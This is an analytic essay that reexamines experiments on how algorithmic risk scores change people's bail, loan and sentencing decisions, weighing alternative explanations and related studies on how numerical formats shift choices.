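These probabilities are lower than the overall rejection rate of 22% because they describe a typical participant judging a typical case. Participants varied widely, and very harsh ones raise the average by more than very lenient ones can lower it, since a rejection rate can't fall below zero. A participant one standard deviation harsher than typical had rejection odds 3.3 times as high, so who made the decision could matter more than whether that person saw a score.

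### Bail: more release at low risk, more detention at high risk

In bail decisions, the score lowered the baseline odds of detention but made detention depend more strongly on perceived risk. Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it.

At a perceived risk of 30%, the log-odds of detention without a score are −2.74 + 0.60 × 3 = −0.94, which gives a 28% chance of detention. With a score, they are −2.74 − 1.14 + 0.87 × 3 = −1.27, which gives a 22% chance. At a perceived risk of 60%, the log-odds are 0.86 without a score and 1.34 with one, so the chance of detention rises from 70% to 79%.

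The two rules cross at a perceived risk of about 42%, where the lower starting level and the steeper slope cancel out (−1.14 + 0.27 × R = 0, so R = 4.2). The score made participants more lenient with defendants below that point and harsher with those above it. The average perceived risk with a score was 38.9%, a little below the crossing, which is consistent with the small overall fall in detention.

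Green and Chen's fitted probabilities show how differently the two rules changed:

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, with score | Rejected, no score | Rejected, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 24% | 46% |
| 70% | 81% | 90% | 51% | 75% |

The loan figures in the bottom two rows are based on little data, because 97% of the perceived risks in the group with a score were 46% or lower.

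The loan result shows risk aversion, but the bail result shows greater sensitivity to risk, which made participants more lenient with many defendants. It is easy to lose this distinction when summarizing the study. Government Technology's news article *Risk Assessment Algorithms Can Unfairly Impact Court Decisions* reports that participants put a higher priority on the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, and only later explains that they also became more likely to release low-risk defendants.

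The article also quotes Green and Chen's statement that the score cut the likelihood of detention "by 6.3 percent" at 30% risk and raised it by 8.7 percent at 60%. Both figures are percentage points, as are most of the changes the study describes as percentages. At 30% risk, the likelihood fell from 28.1% to 21.8%, a reduction of more than a fifth. A 6.3 percent reduction would have taken it only to 26.4%.

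No single explanation of how scores affect decision rules predicts both results. Loss aversion, for example, fits only the bail result, and priming fits only the loan result. Fear of blame probably did not cause either result, because participants earned a flat fee and did not answer to superiors, voters or the press. Green and Chen say they do not know why the results differed between the two settings.

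### The pilot and the retest

Green and Chen ran the main experiment early in the COVID-19 pandemic and were concerned that people might be behaving unusually. They had run a smaller trial in December 2019, in which 240 people judged 100 defendants. Just before the main experiment, they repeated this trial with 250 new people and the same defendants.

The two trials produced very similar results. The correlation between them was 0.94 for average predictions and 0.97 for detention rates, and prediction quality was 0.751 in the first trial and 0.753 in the second. These correlations mainly reflect agreement between the groups on which defendants were risky. The regression on all 8,070 decisions is a more relevant check, and it showed no detectable difference between the trials in the decision rule or in how the score changed it.

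The retest makes it less likely that the pandemic caused the bail result. It did not cover loans, where the score had the larger effect. A sudden recession might well change how people react to an estimated chance of default, so the pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation for the loan result.

### Simulating a score that changes only the estimate

The regression shows that the decision rule changed, but not how many people the change affected. Measuring that requires a comparison with a group whose estimates improved but whose decision rule stayed the same. Green and Chen simulated such a group because the participants who saw the score changed in both respects.

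The researchers used the experimental data to build models of the average prediction and the rate of detention or loan rejection for each person, with and without a score. To test the models, they left out one person at a time and predicted the decisions about that person from the other 299. The predicted rates were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points for detention and 7.3 for loan rejection, though the overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled out. They then applied the models to 4,375 other defendants and 4,231 other borrowers.

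Green and Chen combined the prediction and decision models in every possible way. For example, the prediction model with a score and the decision model without one describe people who learn from the score but keep their old decision rule. For each combination, Green and Chen calculated each person's chance of a negative decision, then simulated the resulting decisions 1,000 times.

| Simulated outcome | No score | Score changes only the estimate | Score changes the estimate and the rule |
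|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications rejected | 22.2% | 14.9% | 23.2% |
| Loan decisions matching the outcome | 70.8% | 75.6% | 70.7% |

Better estimates alone would have cut rejections by 7.3 percentage points, but the change in the rule added 8.3 points, which more than offset that reduction. Among the 4,231 borrowers, the 8.3 points amount to about 350 additional rejections. Green and Chen describe the effect as an 8.3% reduction in government aid, but this figure is also a difference in percentage points. The change in the rule lowers the share of applications approved from 85.1% to 76.8%, so the program would make almost 10% fewer loans.

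The additional rejections also did little to avoid defaults. Rejections of borrowers who repaid rose from 11.5% to 18.1% of all decisions. About four in five of the extra rejections went to people who repaid, close to the share expected from random selection, since 83% of borrowers repaid.

In the bail simulation, by contrast, a score that changed only the estimates would have left detention rates about the same for both races. The change in the rule then lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 5.6 points to 7.5. The share of decisions that matched the outcome rose from 57.7% to 60.4%, and detentions of people who would have complied fell from 27.4% of all decisions to 24.2%.

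A steeper rule can widen the gap in this way because Black defendants in the data had higher perceived risks on average. In the experiment, participants who saw a score put the risk at 35.7% for white defendants and 40.7% for Black defendants. At those risks, the rule without a score gives detention probabilities of about 35% and 43%, while the steeper rule gives about 32% and 42%. The steeper rule lowers the probability more for the defendant at 35.7%, who is well below the crossing point, than for the defendant at 40.7%, who is almost at it.

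The 1.9-point increase may not come entirely from this mechanism. The decision models in the simulations included race, gender, age and criminal history as well as perceived risk, and the score could change the influence of each. If seeing a score also changed how participants treated Black and white defendants with the same perceived risk, that effect would be included in the simulated change in the rule.

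The experiment's raw results are consistent with this but harder to interpret, because the score also lowered perceived risk more for white defendants than for Black ones. Average detention rates fell from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants. The gap between these averages grew from 9.0 percentage points to 9.6. Green and Chen report a larger increase in the overall gap, from 8.8 points to 10.4.

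The simulated racial gap is also much less certain than the simulated increase in loan rejections. The gap widened by 1.9 points, about one standard deviation across simulated trials, so a court with a few thousand defendants could see a wider or narrower gap by chance. The increase in loan rejections is about 15 times the corresponding standard deviation. Green and Chen report p-values below 0.001 for both, but every trial used the same fitted models and varied only the random outcomes of individual decisions, so the p-values leave out the uncertainty from estimating the models on 300 people in each setting.

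## Other explanations of the 2021 result, and whether the change is a fault

Green and Chen inferred each decider's perceived risk from other people's predictions. If those predictions misrepresent the risk the deciders perceived, the regression can show a change in how they weigh risk even when there was none. In an appendix to the 2021 study, Green and Chen consider four other explanations of their results and reject them all, some more convincingly than others.

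### More confidence in the same estimate

People who see a score may trust their own estimate of risk more and so give it more weight. They would then release more of the people they consider safe and detain more of those they consider dangerous, which matches the pattern in the bail decisions.

Green and Chen's main reply is that rejections in the loan setting rose at every level of perceived risk. In their fitted model, participants with a score are twice as likely to reject an applicant even when they perceive the risk as zero (3.2% against 1.6%). Greater certainty that someone will repay should not make rejection more likely. At the end, participants also rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7, and the score made no detectable difference in either setting.

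The loan pattern is a good reason to reject confidence as the cause of the loan result, but the case for rejecting it is weaker for bail. Green and Chen argue from the loan result that greater attention to risk is the more likely cause in both settings. But the two results follow different patterns, so they may well have different causes. And one survey question about the whole task is a rough measure of how sure people felt about each defendant.

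Green and Chen add that more confidence would affect defendants in the same way as more concern about risk, because either would give perceived risk more influence over who goes to jail. Confidence makes no difference in the cost formula for thresholds, because a judge faces the same expected costs whether she is certain that the risk is 30% or only guessing. Greater confidence would therefore still change the decision rule, but it would call for a different remedy, such as telling judges how uncertain the score is.

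### Different estimates among predictors and deciders

The score may have changed the predictors' estimates more than the deciders'. Predictors had to give a percentage, earned a bonus for accuracy and could copy the percentage they were shown. Deciders didn't have to give a number and earned no bonus.

Suppose the loan deciders ignored the score and still thought the average risk was 38.5%. The regression would use an average perceived risk of 24.3% for their decisions, because that was the average estimate of the predictors who saw the score. The deciders would reject as many people as before, but they would seem to have become harsher toward low-risk applicants. If their estimates instead fell half as far as the predictors' did, the mismatch would account for about half of the apparent risk aversion.

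Green and Chen accept that the score may have had a weaker effect on deciders, but they don't think this can explain the loan result. Almost half of the applicants whose perceived risk fell faced a higher rejection rate when participants saw the score. They argue that for these applicants, the score would have had to lower the predictors' estimates and raise the deciders'.

This reply doesn't account for chance. About 41 people decided on each applicant in each group, so the difference between an applicant's two rejection rates has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Even if these people had ignored the score completely, about half of the applicants would have faced a higher rejection rate by chance.

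Rejection rates changed more favorably where perceived risk fell more, which is better evidence that deciders used the scores. Still, deciders may have noticed which applicants had high or low scores without fully absorbing that default is uncommon in general.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found a similar gap within the same people. Their 531 online participants read descriptions of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. For each person described, they estimated the probability of a rearrest within three years and predicted, yes or no, whether it had happened. About half answered both questions before seeing a tool's estimate and could then revise their answers. This group moved its probability estimates substantially toward the tool's but rarely changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it.

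Participants also put the chance of rearrest at 50% on average but predicted a rearrest for 59% of the people they judged, often answering yes when they had put the chance well below half. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyzes the experiment, therefore assesses the probability estimates and the yes-or-no predictions separately.

Neither question was about detention, so this is only indirect evidence about Green and Chen's participants. But it shows that a score can change the percentage a person gives without changing their yes-or-no judgment. The replies answer this explanation less fully than the other three in the appendix, at least for loans.

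### Random noise and other goals

Green and Chen argue that the scores did not merely make decisions more erratic, because the fall in bail detentions was too large to be chance and, in both settings, changes in decisions followed changes in perceived risk. The pattern of loan rejections is further evidence against noise. If enough participants had started guessing to raise the rejection rate from 3% to 6% at a perceived risk of 10%, the same amount of guessing would have raised it only from 24% to 26% at a perceived risk of 50%, where the fitted rate is 46%.

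The remaining explanation in the appendix is that the score changed people's views of the other goals. For instance, people making loan decisions may have come to see less benefit in helping someone repair a house. Green and Chen see little reason why a risk estimate would do this, let alone by enough to cancel out such a large fall in perceived risk. They also say the practical effect would be similar.

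The cost formula supports their second point. Halving the cost of turning away a good borrower lowers the threshold exactly as much as doubling the cost of a default, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Decisions alone therefore cannot show which cost changed. This explanation is compatible with Green and Chen's conclusion, since it describes one way the balance between risk and other goals could shift.

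### Closer agreement about the risk

Two further explanations are possible because of how the study measures perceived risk. Neither comes from a published critique, and Green and Chen do not discuss them.

One explanation is that scores make participants' estimates more alike. Suppose every participant detains a defendant when they estimate the risk at more than 45%, with or without a score. If the average estimate for a defendant is 60%, some participants will estimate less than 45% and release the defendant. When estimates are closer together, fewer will fall below 45%, so more participants will detain. The table shows the share who would detain if their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 or 12 percentage points.

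| Average estimate | Detained, spread of 22 points | Detained, spread of 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 11% |
| 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 89% |

The measured rule becomes much steeper, although nobody's threshold has moved.

Closer agreement is a serious rival explanation for the bail result. In Green and Chen's fitted model, the probability of detention rises more steeply with perceived risk when participants see a score, but the midpoint barely moves. A typical participant is equally likely to detain or release a defendant at a perceived risk of about 46% without a score and 45% with one. A real increase in risk sensitivity could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is right.

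It is unknown whether agreement increased enough to explain the steeper slope of the bail rule, because Green and Chen's figure of about 22 points for the spread of predictions about the same person combines the groups with and without a score. The slope increased by a factor of about 1.45. In the simple model above, a fall in the spread from 26 points to 18, which average 22, would produce that increase. The spread would shrink by about this much if every participant moved a third of the way toward the same score.

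The spread would have to shrink more if participants' decisions also varied for reasons unrelated to their estimates, as they probably did. The disagreement would also have to vary from case to case, because the regression already adjusts for people who are strict in every case, even if they are strict because they always guess high.

Closer agreement cannot explain the loan result. Almost all the applicants had a perceived risk well below the level at which a typical participant would reject half of applicants, and closer agreement should reduce rejections at such low risks. Instead, rejections rose, and the level at which the fitted rule predicts rejecting half of applicants fell from about 69% to 53%.

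Green and Chen could first compare the spread of the predictions they already have from the two groups. If the spread did shrink, a new experiment would have to measure each decider's own estimates. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, recommend asking for beliefs instead of, or alongside, decisions, with a payment rule that rewards honest answers. Researchers could ask for estimates of the same cases after a participant had made all 30 decisions, to avoid reminding people of risk while they decide. Some people might adjust their estimates to justify their decisions. But if individual thresholds were the same with and without scores, closer agreement would be the better explanation.

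If closer agreement among decision-makers is the cause, whether a defendant is detained depends less on who decides the case, which most people would consider an improvement. The gap between Black and white detention rates could still grow, because detention rises more steeply with risk whatever the reason.

### Rejecting the worst-looking fifth

In the loan decisions, participants without a score may also have rejected roughly the worst-looking fifth of applicants, whatever risk they would have estimated for them, instead of comparing each estimate with a threshold. This could explain why they rejected only 22% of applicants even though they greatly overestimated the risk of default.

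If a score lowers the perceived risk of every applicant by the same number of percentage points, their order doesn't change, so people who decide by ranking applicants will reject the same ones as before. But the regression uses the percentages rather than the order, so rejecting an applicant whose perceived risk has fallen from 50% to 35% will count as evidence of a harsher rule.

This fits several features of the loan data. The overall rejection rate hardly changed, and the applicants who did better with the score were mostly those whose perceived risk fell more than other people's. On the best-fit line for the 300 applicants, perceived risk had to fall by about 17 points for the rejection rate to stay the same, slightly more than the average fall of 14.

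The unaided percentages may also have meant little. Many people use percentage scales loosely, and some answer 50% when they have no idea, though their answers can still put cases in a sensible order. Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, danger, and coercion*, asked young adults to read descriptions of mental patients and judge both the probability of violence and whether to force the patient into treatment. The probabilities predicted the views on coercion, which would happen whether people used a fixed threshold or singled out the patients who seemed worst.

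Ranking is less useful for explaining the bail result, where average perceived risk fell by less than two points. It could contribute if the score brought the averages for different defendants closer together. The same ordering would then span a narrower range of percentages, and the rule would look steeper. The score did reduce the effect of a past failure to appear on perceived risk, which hints at this.

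An experiment could test the ranking explanation by changing the mix of applicants. All participants would see scores, but some would judge mostly safe applicants and others mostly risky ones, with a few identical applicants in both batches. People who rank applicants would reject someone with a 20% score more often in the safe batch, while people with a fixed threshold would treat that applicant the same way in either batch. Researchers could tell another group only that about 15 in 100 borrowers default, without showing them individual scores. If that group's estimates of default risk fell but their rejections didn't, they would look just as risk-averse as the people with scores, and seeing a score on each application could not be the cause.

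Even if ranking is the whole explanation, better estimates did not lead to the extra loans that supporters would expect. But in that case the scores would not have made anyone more cautious. Officials would need to know how much risk the program allows, and a score does not include that information.

Hullman and colleagues argue that many experiments leave out information of this kind. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the task, to work out the best decision. To do that, participants need to know how the researchers will score each combination of decision and outcome, and they need to know, or be able to work out, how likely each outcome is. Otherwise they have to guess what problem they are solving, and their guesses will differ.

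Green and Chen paid participants a flat fee and do not describe giving them an overall default rate or a cost for each mistake. This makes it harder to say that one group decided worse than the other, but it does not undermine the finding that scores changed behavior, which rests on random assignment. Omitting the costs made sense because stating them would have fixed the correct threshold, and Green and Chen wanted to see how people set the balance for themselves.

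### How much to infer from online participants

The participants were also laypeople working quickly. In Green and Chen's study, sessions lasted 19 minutes on average, including a tutorial and two surveys, so participants spent less than 40 seconds on a typical case. Fogliato and colleagues timed each case in their own experiment and found a median of 10 seconds. Of the 1,438 people who tried that study, about 900 failed an attention check, a profile that stated which answer to give.

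Bail hearings are short too, but a judge has more to consider than the participants did. Participants read seven facts about a defendant, none of them about a job, a child at home or anything a lawyer had said. They had been told that liberty matters, but had little information about how jail would affect this particular person. Fogliato and colleagues also analyzed real sentencing decisions and found that judges responded to the gravity of the crime as well as to the chance of a rearrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that experiments in general simplify the information real judges face. A score may therefore have more influence on someone reading a short profile than on someone considering a full case.

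The racial findings need particular caution because a racial difference found in one online sample may not appear in another. In 2019, Green and Chen found that scores raised predicted risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect in their larger set of cases and did not find it. They studied predictions, so their result does not contradict the 2021 finding about decision rules.

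Professionals may also respond to a tool for reasons that laypeople don't have. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them. They present experiments with laypeople as the first stage of testing, followed by experiments with professionals and then studies of real decisions. Imai and colleagues have shown that a randomized test in a courtroom is possible, by giving a judge the Public Safety Assessment's scores and recommendation in a randomly selected set of real cases. If a judge in such a trial also recorded an estimate of the risk after each ruling, researchers could compare decisions at the same perceived risk without using other people's estimates.

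### Correction or distortion

If Green and Chen interpret the bail result correctly, people who see a score give risk more weight. Whether this is a fault depends on how much weight risk should have.

Bail laws like Arizona's and Iowa's tell judges to consider whether a defendant might flee or pose a danger. Supporters of the tools can argue that if those are the main questions at the hearing, a judge whose decisions follow the answers more closely is doing the job better. According to Green and Chen's summary, supporters expect accurate predictions to lead to "fairer and less punitive" decisions.

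Green and Chen's simulation gives this argument some support. The steeper rule reduced detention for both races and jailed fewer people who would have complied, so supporters could reasonably call the change a correction.

The argument is strongest if the steeper rule displaces things that should never have counted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish useful facts that a tool does not capture, such as signs of remorse, from noise such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. Giving more weight to risk improves a judge's decisions if it reduces the effect of fatigue, but it changes the policy if it reduces the weight given to the harm that jail will do to a defendant's children. The regression would show a steeper rule in either case, so it cannot distinguish between them.

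Green and Chen object that when a tool changes how all officials weigh risk against other interests, the result is in effect a new policy that came about "without being subject to democratic deliberation or oversight." Bail law also protects liberty and the defendant's ability to prepare a defense, and a statute that names two risks does not specify how much risk is too much, so officials settle that balance case by case. Green and Chen add that judges would give more weight to preventive detention, which is constitutionally contested, and that the burden would fall more heavily on Black defendants.

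*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) similarly examines how California's planned move from cash bail to risk assessment affects the values behind pretrial decisions. It also explores ways to reduce the tool's harm to those values.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because nobody voted for the old balance either. Individual judges set their own thresholds, so the way people decide without a score is not automatically the right policy. But a defendant can challenge a judge's reasons on appeal, and strict and lenient judges partly offset each other across a court. A tool that moves all the judges in the same direction makes the whole court stricter or more lenient, and a defendant has no obvious way to challenge an influence that the judge may not have noticed.

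The objection to the bail result is therefore mainly about procedure. A legislature that compared the two rules might well prefer the steeper one for its lower detention rates, or might reject it for its wider racial gap. It could also set limits on detention in advance and check whether judges stayed within them once they began using the tool.

The loan result is harder to defend as a correction. Giving more weight to the risk of default works against the purpose of the lending program. In the simulation, it also made decisions match outcomes less often, so even a bank would have had little reason to want it.

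## Experiments with law students, judges and numerical trade-offs

Seven years before the bail and loan experiment, the law professor Sonja Starr raised the same question about sentencing. When judges sentence someone who has been convicted, they consider both how likely the person is to commit another crime and how much punishment the person deserves for this one. These considerations can conflict, because a defendant may be dangerous without being especially blameworthy.

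Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, counted at least twenty states whose courts used risk assessment tools in some or all sentencing decisions. Starr doubted defenders' argument that, because judges had always guessed at the risk of reoffending, a tool would only replace a poor guess with a better one. Most judges know that such predictions are difficult, and many may discount their own guesses for that reason. A number that looks scientific could persuade them to give the risk more weight.

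### Two jewelry thieves

Starr gave 83 criminal law students the same two invented cases and asked them to recommend a sentence of up to 20 years in each. Both defendants had stolen $100,000 worth of jewelry, and each had one earlier conviction, for underage drinking. Robert was a married, college-educated executive at a jewelry chain who was worried about the cost of his daughters' education. He stole from the chain's stores over an extended period and replaced the jewels with fakes. William was 21, single, unemployed and an alcoholic. He had dropped out of high school and had siblings in prison. He was at a mall looking for work when he saw an open display case and grabbed what was in it.

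Starr wrote the cases so that the more blameworthy defendant would be the less risky one. Robert's crime took planning and deceit, and it arguably had more victims, since customers bought the fakes. William's background suggested a higher risk of reoffending. About half the students also read a paragraph that explained a fictional risk assessment tool and gave its ratings of "low risk" for Robert and "moderate-to-high risk" for William.

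| Students who gave | No score | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Robert the longer sentence | 17 | 8 |
| Both the same sentence | 13 | 9 |
| William the longer sentence | 13 | 23 |

William's average sentence was about 0.7 years shorter than Robert's without scores and about a year longer with them. This shift of 1.67 years is a third of the five-year average sentence. The scores added about 0.8 years to William's sentence and took about 0.9 years off Robert's. This pattern resembles the greater risk sensitivity that Green and Chen later found in bail decisions. The overall shift is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in Robert's sentence could be, because its standard error is 0.7 years.

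Starr concludes that the scores probably led at least some students to put more emphasis on risk. She calls the evidence suggestive because the study was small, a real case is far more detailed than a four-paragraph story, and experienced judges may be harder to influence than students.

### A changed estimate or a changed weight

The scores could also have changed what the students believed about the two men. Students without scores had to estimate how likely each man was to reoffend. Some may have thought that an executive who had deceived his employer for so long would do it again. If the "low risk" rating corrected that impression, the scores could have changed the sentences even if students gave risk the same weight.

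An invented example shows how both explanations can produce the same sentences. Suppose students add 2.7 years to Robert's sentence because his conduct was worse, and add one year to William's for every ten points by which they think his risk exceeds Robert's. If they think the difference is 20 points, William's sentence will be 0.7 years shorter than Robert's, as it was without scores. If the scores convince them that the difference is 37 points, William's sentence will be a year longer, as it was with scores. But it will also be a year longer if they still think the difference is 20 points and now add 1.85 years for every ten points.

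Starr recorded only the sentences, so recruiting more students would not solve this problem. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to measure the risk estimate, as Green and Chen did, or design the task to keep it constant.

### Poverty as an excuse and as a warning

Six years later, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) partly answered Starr's question about experienced judges in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. They asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offense. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. In two versions, the man was relatively poor, a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school. In the other two, he was affluent, a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair included a risk assessment, which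 put him at moderate to high risk in both cases.

The table shows how likely the judges were to choose jail or prison. The figures come from *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study.

| Defendant | No risk assessment | With risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% |

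Judges were more lenient with the poor defendant when they had no assessment, but more lenient with the affluent one when they had it. If the four groups of judges were the same size, these changes almost cancelled out, and the overall incarceration rate was about 53% with or without the assessment. A court that tracked only the overall rate would have missed both changes.

Skeem and colleagues attribute the reversal to the two ways a judge can interpret poverty. A judge may see a hard life as a partial excuse when considering blame, but see unemployment and a lack of schooling as warning signs when considering future crime. In a survey they cite, eight out of ten judges said that a sentence should reflect both blame and risk. An assessment that directs attention to risk could therefore lead judges to treat poverty as a reason for prison instead of leniency.

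This would be a change in how judges weigh risk. But Skeem and colleagues also suggest that stereotypes may have led judges to take the same score to mean that the poor defendant was much more dangerous, which would be a change in their estimate of the risk. The researchers did not ask judges how likely they thought a new offense was, so the results don't distinguish between the two changes.

The result for the affluent defendant is some evidence that the assessment changed how much weight judges gave to risk. A rating of moderate to high risk should make a computer technician look more dangerous than most judges would have assumed, yet they became less likely to lock him up. This makes more sense if the assessment made judges think about risk in general, and they then took his degree and job as signs that he was safe.

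The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for either change alone. With about 85 judges in each group, each 15-point change is roughly twice its standard error, while the 30-point swing between the two defendants is nearly three times its standard error. The researchers had tentatively expected the assessment to affect both defendants alike, so the finding needs to be replicated. They chose a case on the border between probation and incarceration, where a judge has the most discretion, and they expect a weaker effect in real courtrooms. The result may also apply less to bail, because a judge is not supposed to punish anyone before trial and so has less reason to consider blame.

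### A teenager who admitted theft

In a third experiment, with judges from juvenile and other courts, a risk rating made much less difference. Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, surveyed 170 judges, nearly all American, and analyzed the responses of the 139 who passed two attention checks. The judges read about Steve, an adolescent who had pleaded guilty to a minor theft. In one version, Steve had a history of violence, used drugs, missed school and possibly belonged to a gang. In the other, he worked steadily, was committed to school and felt remorse. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported risk assessment tool" had rated him high or low risk, in line with the description.

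| Judges recommending | No tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Residential placement or custody, high-risk Steve | 48.8% | 56.0% |
| Residential placement or custody, low-risk Steve | 2.9% | 0% |
| Intensive programs, high-risk Steve | 78.6% | 96.0% |
| Intensive programs, low-risk Steve | 16.1% | 12.1% |

The tool had no detectable effect on where judges wanted to send Steve. Judges recommended more intensive programs for the high-risk version when they saw the rating, but the difference in the tool's effect between the two versions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

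The placement result is weak evidence that ratings don't affect judges' custody decisions. Only 28 judges read about the high-risk Steve with a rating and 45 without one, so the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 13 points. The study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Skeem and colleagues found. The rating also added little that judges could not have worked out from the description. Fewer than one in ten of the judges invited took part.

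Jonnson and Viljoen did ask judges what they thought of Steve, which gives a rough measure of perceived risk. Judges rated their agreement with ten statements from 0 to 5, including one that he would probably be a lifelong criminal. They agreed with that statement much more when the story described him as high risk (2.47 against 0.53), but the tool's rating made no detectable difference to their agreement with any of the ten. If judges recommended more intensive programs without changing their view of Steve, they may have become more willing to act on the same perceived risk. However, a statement about a whole lifetime is a crude substitute for an estimate of reoffending, and the groups may have been too small to reveal modest changes in opinion.

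The rating also made judges' program recommendations for the high-risk Steve more alike, reducing their standard deviation by about a third, from 0.76 to 0.50. This is relevant to whether Green and Chen's steeper bail rule reflects closer agreement about the risk, but only indirectly, because Jonnson and Viljoen measured agreement about programs. They also found no similar effect for placements.

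### Numbers on one side of a choice

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants usually chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly chose which quality to show in numbers and which to show in words or pictures, while keeping the information itself the same.

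In one experiment, Hotel Luxe had five stars and cost $400 a night, while Hotel Milton had three stars and cost $100. When participants saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the Luxe. When they saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, 33.0% did. In 20 of the 21 experiments, people favored whichever option was better on the feature shown in numbers. The other experiment tested a possible explanation.

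Pictures of money may make a price difference look smaller. A second experiment is more informative because it avoided this problem and involved likelihoods. Two thousand people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance in the company (95% against 80%), and the other was more likely to stay (90% against 70%). Participants who saw words in place of a number also saw what the words meant, for example that "almost certain" was 95% and "likely" was 70%.

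| How participants saw the likelihoods | Chose the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
| Both in words | 32.7% |
| Both in numbers | 27.9% |
| Advancing in numbers, staying in words | 44.2% |
| Staying in numbers, advancing in words | 21.8% |

Participants could see exactly what the words meant, so they probably didn't choose differently because they estimated the likelihoods differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can give a likelihood more weight just because they see it as a number. People chose similarly when both likelihoods were in words and when both were in numbers, so the distortion came from showing one in words and the other as a number.

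Giving a judge a risk score is most like switching from describing both likelihoods in words to stating one as a number and leaving the other in words. That switch moved choices by about 11 points toward whichever option the number supported.

The effect persisted when it cost participants money. In a hiring experiment, participants chose one of two workers and earned a bonus for each trivia question that worker answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores on a math game and a game about angles, one as a number and the other as a bar. The math score predicted trivia performance better. Participants who saw the angles score as a number relied on it more and earned 6% less than those who saw the math score as a number.

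### One hotel at a time

Judges and loan officers usually decide about one person at a time instead of choosing between two. Chang and colleagues tested a similar situation in an experiment described in their *Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"*, showing each of 1,000 people only one of the two hotels and asking whether they would book it.

For the Luxe, the effect was larger than before. When its rating was in numbers, 72.4% would book it, and when its price was in numbers, 40.2% would. For the Milton, the format made no detectable difference. With its price in numbers, 45.4% would book it, and with its rating in numbers, 49.6% would. If people always gave more weight to numbers, showing the Milton's low price of $100 as a number should have attracted more bookings.

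The effect can therefore occur when people judge a single option, but not for every option. The Milton result is a reason to doubt that a low numerical risk score will help a defendant as much as a high one hurts. The comparison is loose because each version of the experiment changed the format of both qualities at once. Bookings for the Luxe may have risen because the excellent rating was given as a number, because the high price was not, or for both reasons.

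### Why numbers have this pull

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to ease of comparison. People can see at a glance that 80 is more than 50, and by how much, but comparing two descriptions takes more work. The researchers tested this by making the numbers harder to compare. They asked 2,000 people to choose between two proposals for a city park, one with a higher score for community benefit and the other with a higher score for efficiency. Some saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values written as 51/68 and 23/92.

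When the numbers were easy, 84.1% of participants chose the park with the greater benefit if its benefit score was given in numbers, compared with 75.0% if the efficiency score was given in numbers instead. With awkward fractions, the figures were 72.7% and 78.4%, so the advantage of numbers disappeared and reversed slightly. A second experiment with different values also found a weaker effect for awkward numbers.

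A nationally representative sample of 602 American adults chose which of two charities should receive a dollar. The format changed the share choosing one of the charities by 30 percentage points. This effect grew by about 10 points for each step on a six-point scale of how comfortable people said they were with numbers. Researchers also tested people's skill with numbers, which made no detectable difference to the effect.

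Chang and colleagues also found evidence against several other explanations. The effect remained when participants saw a range of numbers instead of a precise figure, saw familiar letter grades instead of percentages, or had to wait ten seconds before choosing. People remembered numbers slightly better than pictures, but this did not explain their choices.

Most risk scores, such as round percentages or the PSA's six-point scales, are easy to compare. If ease of comparison is the cause, officials who are comfortable with statistics may be more susceptible than their colleagues. Training that only makes officials more comfortable with numbers could then make the problem worse. The prediction about training is a guess based on differences between people, because nobody in these experiments received such training.

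### From hotel prices to a defendant's liberty

In a bail hearing, unlike in these choices, the judge decides whether to detain or release one defendant. A defendant in jail can hardly miss court or commit a crime in the community, so detention does better than release on the quality the score measures, even when the score is low. If seeing the score leads judges to give that quality more weight, the prediction is that they will detain more people at every level of perceived risk. This fits Green and Chen's loan result, but not their bail result, in which participants were more lenient toward low-risk defendants.

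The bail result would be easier to explain if participants compared each score with a typical one and counted a low score in a defendant's favor. Judging 30 defendants in a row may have encouraged such comparisons, but so may judging 30 loans. Ease of comparison alone therefore cannot explain why the two results differed.

Participants in Chang and colleagues' experiments always saw both qualities, one in numbers and the other in words or pictures, but a bail file may contain nothing about how a week in jail would affect the defendant. The imbalance between risk and liberty could then be greater than in the experiments, though part of it would come from the missing information and would exist without a score.

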